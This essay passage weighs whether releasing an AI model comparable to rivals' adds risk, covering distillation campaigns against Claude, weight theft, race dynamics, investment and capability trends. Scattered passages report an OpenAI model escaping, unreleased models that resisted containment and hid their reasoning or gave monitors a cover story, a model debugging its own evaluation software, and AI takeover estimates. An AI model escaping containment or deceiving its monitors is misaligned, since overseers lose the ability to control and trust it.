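In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

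Google (2026) reported in the same month that private companies around the world frequently tried to extract the abilities of its models. *Same AI, Different Mission* (2026), a summary of Google's findings, reports that these attempts involved more than 100,000 prompts.

The companies making these accusations compete with the alleged copyists and supplied all the figures. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the copies improved. Researchers have transferred advanced abilities with as few as 1,000 examples, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could improve a copy more than 13 million ordinary ones.

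Even so, distillation is the best-documented way for a closed model's abilities to spread after release. Each widely available frontier model adds another source to copy. All three developers that Anthropic accused have published open-weight models, so abilities copied from a closed product can end up in models that anyone can download and alter.

#### What one more source adds

Suppose three comparable models are on sale, and each developer detects and stops anyone copying its model after two million exchanges. Someone copying all three can collect six million answers. A fourth comparable model with equally good detection raises the limit to eight million, which helps a copier who needs more than six million answers but makes no difference to one who needs only five million. If the fourth developer stopped copying after 100,000 exchanges, its model would add almost nothing in either case.

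The fourth model helps copyists more if it is clearly better at something, such as programming, because they can learn each subject from the best available model. It also helps them more if the other developers get much better at blocking copying, since it then becomes the easiest model to copy. To count as comparable, the fourth model therefore has to be as well protected against distillation as its rivals. Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests don't measure that protection.

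Copyists appear to want the strongest models. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, illicit distillation was the only kind of case in which offenders used its most advanced models, the Fable and Mythos class. MiniMax's alleged switch to a new Claude model within a day also suggests this preference. A release that surpasses existing models gives copyists something they couldn't get before, while one that only matches its rivals mostly gives them a substitute. This part of the diffusion objection is therefore much stronger against the first company to reach a level of capability than against the third or fourth.

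Attack methods can spread between attackers, as well as AI abilities. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out attacks largely without human help. By September 2026 Anthropic was finding this method among every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Some had downloaded free software that organises the attack and assigns tasks to AI models. If such software works with several developers' models, a new model comparable to them gives attackers one more option but is not the reason the method spread.

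### Stolen weights, insiders and accidents

Closed models are about four to seven months ahead of open-weight ones at hacking, so a thief who stole a frontier model's weights would gain that lead without the safeguards. A second theft of an equally capable model would add much less. Having more developers therefore increases the risk from theft mainly by making the first theft more likely.

The threat reports describe many thefts of access to models but no theft of a frontier model's weights. In February 2026 Google said it had not seen state-backed hacking groups directly attack frontier models. In May its Threat Intelligence Group described the models themselves as "highly resilient to direct compromise" and said attackers were targeting the software that connects them to other systems.

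The most determined attempt in these records came from a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. According to Anthropic, the criminal tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The criminal also stole access keys from an AI company that used several providers' models, and used the keys to attack other targets. The failure to reach the Claude model is encouraging about the largest developers' defences, though companies can report only the thefts they know about and are willing to disclose.

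Releasing a model creates the risk that customers' access keys will be stolen. A key lets a customer's software use the model, and a thief can use it to run attacks at the customer's expense and under the customer's name. One hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. If Anthropic had sold no access, there would have been no keys to steal. But a thief who can steal keys to a rival's equally capable model gains little from being able to steal Anthropic's too.

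Most of the risk of losing a model's weights comes from building and keeping the model. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing the weights while only its own staff use the model. If it sells access to customers, it may have to run copies in more data centres and give more engineers access to the weights, which might raise the chance to 1.2 per cent. The release would then add 0.2 percentage points, and the other 1 point would come from having built and kept the model.

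How a company releases a model can affect how much risk it adds and how much use it only diverts from rivals. Weights kept in the developer's own data centres face fewer new dangers than weights given to customers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model's weights. A developer that serves a model only through its own interface avoids the risk of customers leaking the weights.

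The risk from insiders also comes mainly from building a model rather than releasing it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. He could have taken them whether or not Google sold its models to the public. Staff may also be able to use unreleased models with fewer restrictions than customers face. The threat reports cover outside users, so they don't show how often staff abuse this access.

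Accidents inside a company, such as the escape of OpenAI's unreleased model, also come mostly from building models rather than releasing them. Release matters more for accidents when the weights are open. Tse and colleagues warn that people who adapt an open-weight model can unintentionally weaken its safety training, even with harmless data. A flaw in a popular open-weight model can also cause many products to fail at once, and the developer can't make everyone install a fix. Releasing another comparable model might make such widespread failures less likely, since fewer products would depend on the same model, but the new model would have its own flaws.

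### Help for defenders and outside researchers

Wider access also helps people who try to prevent harm. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. Google's AI agent Big Sleep, which looks for unknown software flaws, helped find one that attackers were about to use, and Google stopped them.

If attackers could do equally well with a rival's model, however, defenders usually could too. A developer that dismisses the extra misuse from its release because attackers have other options therefore can't count all the help the release gives defenders as a benefit. Big Sleep is also Google's own tool, so its success shows the value of having a strong model more than the value of selling one.

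Tse and colleagues note that security teams can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where they can also analyse sensitive data. Outside researchers can check the developer's claims and study how the model works internally, which most interfaces to closed models don't allow. The first strong open-weight model therefore helps both groups much more than another closed model would.

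The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has used this benefit to argue for tolerating some dangerous releases. In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones. Greenblatt estimated that if developers published the weights of models with this ability, about 100,000 more people a year would die in expectation than if only well-protected closed models had it. Most of these expected deaths come from a slightly higher chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people.

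Greenblatt still thought the benefits probably outweighed the deaths, because he was more worried about people losing control of much more powerful AI later. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps a fifth of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. On those figures, a release that killed 100,000 people would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it lowered the later toll by one part in 16,000. He thought open-weight models could do that by letting outside researchers alter and examine them, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

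The argument is weakest on whether such releases lower the later risk at all. Greenblatt accepts that open weights would also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably harmful. He doesn't calculate the net effect, and if it is slightly harmful, the same enormous numbers become a reason against release. He is uncertain enough that he doesn't campaign for these releases, and he thinks a company that made one without the approval of an impartial outside body would be acting aggressively. He wants developers at least to remove dangerous virology material from the training data and press for better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

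Greenblatt thought his conclusion would probably reverse once models could speed up AI research substantially, for example by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, which suggests that the strongest models may be approaching that point. Greenblatt also thought it would be bad to publish weights that revealed important new techniques to other developers, which is the most direct form of the diffusion objection.

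His estimate compares a world with such open-weight models to one without them. Once the first is available, both would-be attackers and safety researchers can download it, so a second of equal ability adds much less to either the deaths or the research.

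## What rivals and investors did after comparable releases

Three of the objections to premise 4 are predictions that, after a release, rivals will hurry, investors will pay for larger training runs, and every developer will find it harder to slow down for safety. Enough comparable releases have happened since late 2022 to check these predictions against events.

A company can change a launch date, cut a price, move staff or shorten its tests within days. Training a new model takes weeks or months, and building data centres takes years. If a company responds to a rival's model by releasing its own within a month, it must therefore have trained that model already, so the rival's release can have influenced only the last steps.

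The table lists six releases and OpenAI's next strong model after each. The scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, with GPT-5 fixed at 150.

| Release | Score | OpenAI model it faced | OpenAI's next strong model | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | o3-mini, 141.5 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 23 |
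| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 161.1 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | 164 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 162 | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | 174 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | GPT-6.2 Astra, about the same | 8 |

### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's managers declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved several teams to speed up AI work, according to New York Times reporting cited in City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. In January 2023 the Times described an internal presentation with plans for more than 20 new products and a version of Google's search engine with chatbot features that year, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry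 Page and Sergey Brin* (2023). Google also set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. OpenAI's Sam Altman joked on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, later said that "in a different world" the company would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway. According to NDTV, he added that the product was not yet good enough for people to have accepted it from Google.

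If Pichai is right, ChatGPT brought Google's chatbot forward by only months. But his account also supports the critics, because it means Google launched the chatbot before it met the company's usual standard. The reported plan to accept more risk supports them too, and Google wrote it at the time, when it had no reason to exaggerate OpenAI's influence.

ChatGPT had no great technical lead. Google had been developing chatbots for years, and its PaLM 2 model of May 2023 scored 114.7 on Epoch's index, close to the 113.0 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. ChatGPT's popularity alarmed Google, so a release can make rival companies hurry even if the model is no more capable than theirs. However, ChatGPT was the first chatbot to attract a mass audience, and a fourth or fifth similar one would presumably cause much less alarm.

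### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and published its weights. A week later OpenAI's Sam Altman called it impressive and wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had announced in December, before R1 came out, that the model would be released around the end of January.

The larger o3 model came out later than planned. OpenAI had said in December that o3 would follow shortly after o3-mini. In February Altman said that the company would not sell o3 separately, and in April he reversed that decision. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, almost three months after R1.

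R1's clearest effect was that OpenAI let people on its free plan use o3-mini, the first model it had offered them that reasons step by step before answering. OpenAI also began to show users more of the model's reasoning, as DeepSeek did. Free access brings in new users, which matters for premise 3 even if no rival trains a model any sooner.

Gemini 3 provoked a stronger reaction. Google released it on 18 November 2025 to billions of users across its products. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff it was "a critical time for ChatGPT", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI delayed its advertising plans, its shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman also encouraged temporary transfers between teams and announced daily calls for the people improving the chatbot, according to LLMrefs' *OpenAI declares "code red" as Google catches up in AI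 race*.

OpenAI had reason to worry about losing customers. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had used ChatGPT every day for three years, but after two hours with Gemini 3 he announced that he was giving up ChatGPT (Smith, 2025, *‘I’m not going back’*). He is one well-known user, but a developer that sees such messages will expect many others to follow.

GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped, but that the code red was not why the model was coming out that week. She was probably right about most of the work, because a model of that size could not have been trained from scratch in the 23 days after Gemini 3's release. OpenAI had also put ChatGPT under a lower-level "code orange" before Gemini 3 came out.

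Gemini 3 was about three points ahead of OpenAI's best model, so OpenAI was reacting to a leader. The projects it delayed were commercial, and it moved staff to improving its customer chatbot. It sped up one kind of work by slowing another, whereas race models treat speed as a single choice. There is no published report that OpenAI moved staff out of safety work.

Afterwards OpenAI released models more often. GPT-5.1 came 98 days after GPT-5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 within the next 161 days. Each was a smaller step, and the yearly rate of progress on the index stayed close to its earlier level. More frequent releases still matter for safety because each one needs its own tests.

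### Two near-ties in autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 164, with Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable ahead in programming. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the two tied on another independent index.

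OpenAI had been showing Astra's mathematical results for weeks before this and explaining why its hacking ability called for stronger safeguards. The model clearly existed before Anthropic released Fable 5.1, so that launch could have changed Astra's release date by a few days at most.

The next pair of releases followed within eleven weeks. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with 174 points, five more than Astra's score at the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it on 17 November. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published the day Fable 5.2 launched, Mollick (2026) called competing models from OpenAI and Google "inevitable" and expected them soon. GPT-6.2 Astra was thus the comparable release, and Google and Anthropic have had less than three weeks to react to it.

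The clearest sign of competition was the price. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic cut the price of its top model by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Eight days later, OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, also a fifth less than before. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 had also had identical prices. Falling costs may explain part of the cut, but they are unlikely to explain why the two companies' prices matched twice.

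Cheaper models get more use. Based on Demirer and colleagues' estimate of how people respond to price, a one-fifth price cut across the whole market would increase use by less than 28 per cent in the short run. So far, prices have been cut only for certain models, but some of the extra use would be new rather than diverted from rivals.

OpenAI also marketed its model by comparing it directly with Anthropic's. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5 per cent of the cost, although Fable's result left out nine tasks that a fallback model had handled. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of 206 tasks but found it poor at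 software engineering.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI dropped its access limits to win customers. Anthropic sold Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans but kept Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer safeguards, for vetted groups, according to Linford (2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). OpenAI had restricted advanced hacking tasks when it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to Kanchwala (2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra; Claims Lead Over Claude Fable 5.1*).

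OpenAI's staging did get shorter between September and November. In September, some organisations had GPT-6 Astra days before ordinary paying users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached paying ChatGPT users and outside developers on the same day, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The November release was a smaller upgrade, which may be enough to explain the shorter staging.

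### Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic built the first version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and used it for safety research instead of selling it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4, and said it had waited until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

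Anthropic was thus using premise 1 to decide when to release. The rule kept Claude from starting the chatbot race, but OpenAI started it within months. Holding Claude back postponed the race by at most half a year and left OpenAI with the best-known product. Pichai's account suggests that it did postpone the race, since a public Claude in mid-2022 might have alarmed Google sooner. But a small company's chatbot might also have attracted little notice.

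The second case is better documented. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in widely used software first.

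OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days later. Whether it was comparable to Mythos Preview depends on the ability. In CAISI's tests, the two nearly tied on rewriting programs in another language, but GPT-5.5 scored well below Mythos Preview on building attacks on known browser flaws. Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back because of its hacking ability, and holding it back still kept some of that ability from attackers after GPT-5.5 came out.

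Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but with strict safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When its filters flagged a request from another company's software, Fable 5 refused, or the software could retry with the older Claude Opus 4.8. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8 per cent of tasks, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

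The delay therefore gave defenders two months to use the model while Anthropic prepared its filters. It probably did more good than the delay in 2022, because Anthropic spent the time on a specific danger and gave a head start to the people best placed to reduce it. The advantage didn't last long, since by September OpenAI was reporting a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, though it released that model with limits too.

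In both cases, the models were at least as capable as the best public ones. No one has documented a developer holding back a model merely as good as its rivals' to keep the race slow. Such a case would test the substitution claim most directly, but companies have little reason to publicise one.

### Time for safety testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities. Some testers had less than a week before the launch of o3, while one person who had tested GPT-4 said they were given six months. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing time. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

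Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model card describing the model's safety tests. The company said that the first version was experimental and that it had tested the model's safety before release. If so, competitive pressure limited what outsiders could check before people began to use the model, but did not necessarily affect the tests.

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Anthropic acknowledged in its safety report that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating that same model, and that a misaligned model could have exploited this. Days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's new law by releasing GPT-5.3 Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards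 applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

These reports are good evidence that developers rush testing, but weaker evidence about the effect of comparable releases, since a leader also rushes to stay ahead. The number of days spent is also a poor measure of how good the testing was. An automated test can finish in hours what used to take a team a week, but it still takes weeks to train a model to be as harmful as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to give experts time to probe it.

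Some evidence also points against a steady decline. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after a model escaped. A spokesperson said in November that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

#### Staff who want models kept inside

That statement was a reply to Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources told Mills that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased ones could be released safely. The sources described models that were hard to contain in internal tests and hid their reasoning or gave monitors a cover story. Some staff want to keep future frontier models internal, and others want to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

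Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. The reply is fair because the risks of escape and theft come mostly from building a model.

Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported another interpretation of the story, that AI companies advertise their products by calling them too powerful to sell. Anonymous employees who criticise their executives are probably not advertising for their companies, although the companies may still benefit.

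The staff's account also affects premise 1. A company whose public model ties with a rival's may have unreleased models that are well ahead of both. If competition pushes that company to release the next one sooner, the comparable release will have had a harmful effect even though it was safe by itself.

### Investment

A developer has to raise money long before it finishes a model, and it does so partly by showing that it can keep up with rivals. Weeks after Claude went on sale in 2023, TechCrunch published details of Anthropic's pitch to investors. The company planned to spend a billion dollars on a model ten times as capable as any then available, and argued that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic raised $450 million that May.

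The company's valuation later rose much faster than its position on the index.

| Anthropic's funding round | Raised | Valuation | Its best model | Highest score at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 141.8 | 142.7 |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 144.4 | 150.0 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 155.0 | 156.2 |

Anthropic's valuation tripled between March and September 2025, while its average score went from about one point behind the leader to more than five. Investors were apparently responding to its revenue, which Anthropic said had grown from an annual rate of about $1 billion at the start of the year to more than $5 billion by August. Much of that revenue came from programmers, who preferred Claude even when its average score trailed. To attract investors, then, a model has to be comparable to its rivals at something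 customers will pay for, which an average score measures poorly.

Some companies have raised money before releasing a model. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 without a product. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion in 2025, a year before it released a model. A company can therefore raise money without matching its rivals' models, but these sums are small beside the tens of billions it needs to stay at the frontier, and investors want to see sales before providing that much.

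Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is the case that best supports the investment objection. It scored 150.0 on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and three points below Gemini 3 Pro. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, dates the boom in AI agents from its release and argues that agents use so much computing power that the industry needs all the data centres it is building. A model that only matched its rivals therefore seems to have created a great deal of new demand. But Thompson adds that the model mattered less than changes to Claude Code, the software in which programmers used it. Anthropic could have made those changes without a new model, so the boom is better evidence for the effect of a good product than of a comparable model.

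DeepSeek's R1 at first made investors wonder whether cheap models would make expensive chips unnecessary, and on 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value. Within two weeks, Alphabet, Google's parent company, said it would spend about $75 billion on equipment that year, up from roughly $50 billion, and Amazon announced plans for about $100 billion. R1 did not make the big companies spend less, but it probably did not make them spend more either, because Microsoft had announced $80 billion, and OpenAI and its partners had announced the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, before R1 drew much attention outside China.

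Later releases followed the same order of events. On 6 November 2025, twelve days before Gemini 3 came out, Altman said that OpenAI had about $1.4 trillion in computing commitments. Latent Space calls GPT-6 Astra the first Stargate model, so OpenAI began to arrange its computing power about 19 months before the near-tie with Fable 5.1. In these cases investment led to parity, which is the reverse of what the investment objection expects.

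Commitments of this size make restraint harder, because a company that owes payments for years of computing has to keep its customers and can't easily hold back a model while a rival sells one as good. In headlines from October 2026, Yicai reported that Anthropic was heading for a stock-market listing with ten years of computing bills ahead of it, and that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. On the day Anthropic filed for the listing, OpenAI launched a new model at half the earlier price. Anthropic has since listed its shares.

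Investors may eventually limit total funding for AI. Big listings by AI companies are adding to the supply of shares that investors must absorb, and analysts quoted in Reuters' *Giant AI stock listings undercut key source of support for US stocks* (2026) said such increases have often come before a weak market. If money becomes scarce, one more comparable developer might take funds from its rivals instead of adding to the total. That would weaken the objection that a comparable release increases total investment, just as diverting users from rivals weakens the objection that it increases total use.

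### Whether the capability trend changed

If comparable releases speed up the whole industry, the best public models should improve faster once several companies have comparable models. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 6 a year for models that don't reason step by step. The first of the following rates covers the year in which no released model clearly beat GPT-4. The others are simple calculations from the record scores at the start and end of each period.

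| Period | First score | Last score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, March 2023 to February 2024 | 126.2 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Gemini 2.0 Flash, to February 2025 (no reasoning models) | 126.5 | 135.8 | 9.9 |
| o1-mini to GPT-5, September 2024 to August 2025 | 136.6 | 150.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, August 2025 to June 2026 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 14.9 |

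The first two rows are the best support in the index for acceleration. The top score hardly moved until Anthropic matched GPT-4, and it rose by nearly ten points in the following year. Three companies then took the lead in turn.

But other things changed at the same time. Large numbers of Nvidia's H100 chips reached developers during 2023, in time to train the models of 2024. GPT-4's score is also uncertain (90 per cent range 120.8 to 130.1), so the first year's progress may have been faster or slower than it looks. Release dates also don't show when companies did the work. Anthropic, for example, had started on Claude 3 long before it caught up.

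The later jump to about 14 points a year has a clearer technical cause. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. That method spread quickly. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview and scored four points higher, though it still trailed the full o1. The spread of the method therefore explains part of the pace, but the method came from OpenAI, the leader, and R1 largely followed it.

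The last two rows are evidence against acceleration. Competition at the top became much closer after August 2025. Google took the record from OpenAI, OpenAI took it back, and Anthropic then led for the first time since 2024. But the rate barely changed, going from 14.8 to 14.9 points a year.

This result depends on where the period is split. Splitting it at GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 instead gives 12.8 points a year before and 18.2 after, which would be a sharp acceleration. Each record-holder scored within about two points of the trend line, or nearly two months of progress, so small effects would not stand out. If Gemini 3 brought GPT-5.2 forward by a month, that would raise the top score by only about 1.2 points for that month. If close competition raised the yearly rate by a tenth, the total after nine months would be only about one point higher.

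#### Fable 5.2 and the trend

Fable 5.2 scored at the upper edge of the trend's 90 per cent range for that week, which reaches 174, against a trend line of about 168. However, Epoch fitted the line to data from 1 September, and it revises old scores as new results come in. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 at launch to 169 by November, and Fable 5's rose from 161 in June, as ProPakistani reported, to 162.5 by September. If the whole scale has drifted up by three points since the line was fitted, Fable 5.2 was about three points above trend, or two and a half months early. In either case, one high score can't establish a faster pace, and GPT-6.2 Astra only matched it.

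In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to the technology news site Decrypt, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and it credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and better organisation. This account is useful because it covers unreleased models, but Google compared its pace with its own past, not with what its pace would have been if rivals had released less. A month later, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

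#### Shared causes

Developers end up with comparable models largely because they buy chips from the same few suppliers, raise money from overlapping investors, hire from one another and read the same research. When a new generation of chips arrives, several companies can train a better model at about the same time. Their releases then come close together, with similar scores, and investment rises, whether or not any of them reacted to the others.

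Suppose two companies receive the same new chips in March and each needs six months to train and test a model. Both release in September, a few days apart, and both then raise money on the strength of the results. An outsider sees a release, what looks like a quick response from a rival, and a rush of investment, as critics of such releases predict. But if one company had held its model back, the other would have released on the same day, and most of the money might have gone to it. An outsider would see something similar if each release had spurred the other.

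Another problem is that the index covers only public models, so it omits the models that alarmed employees in November. If a rival's release leads a company to put more effort into training but keep the resulting model internal, the top public score won't change.

Documents written before a rival's launch would be better evidence than more scores. Comparing GPT-5.2's actual release date and the planned length of its safety tests with a schedule from October 2025 would show what Gemini 3 changed. Companies have such schedules, and outside evaluators with the access Amodei has proposed could compare the plans from before and after the launch without publishing them.
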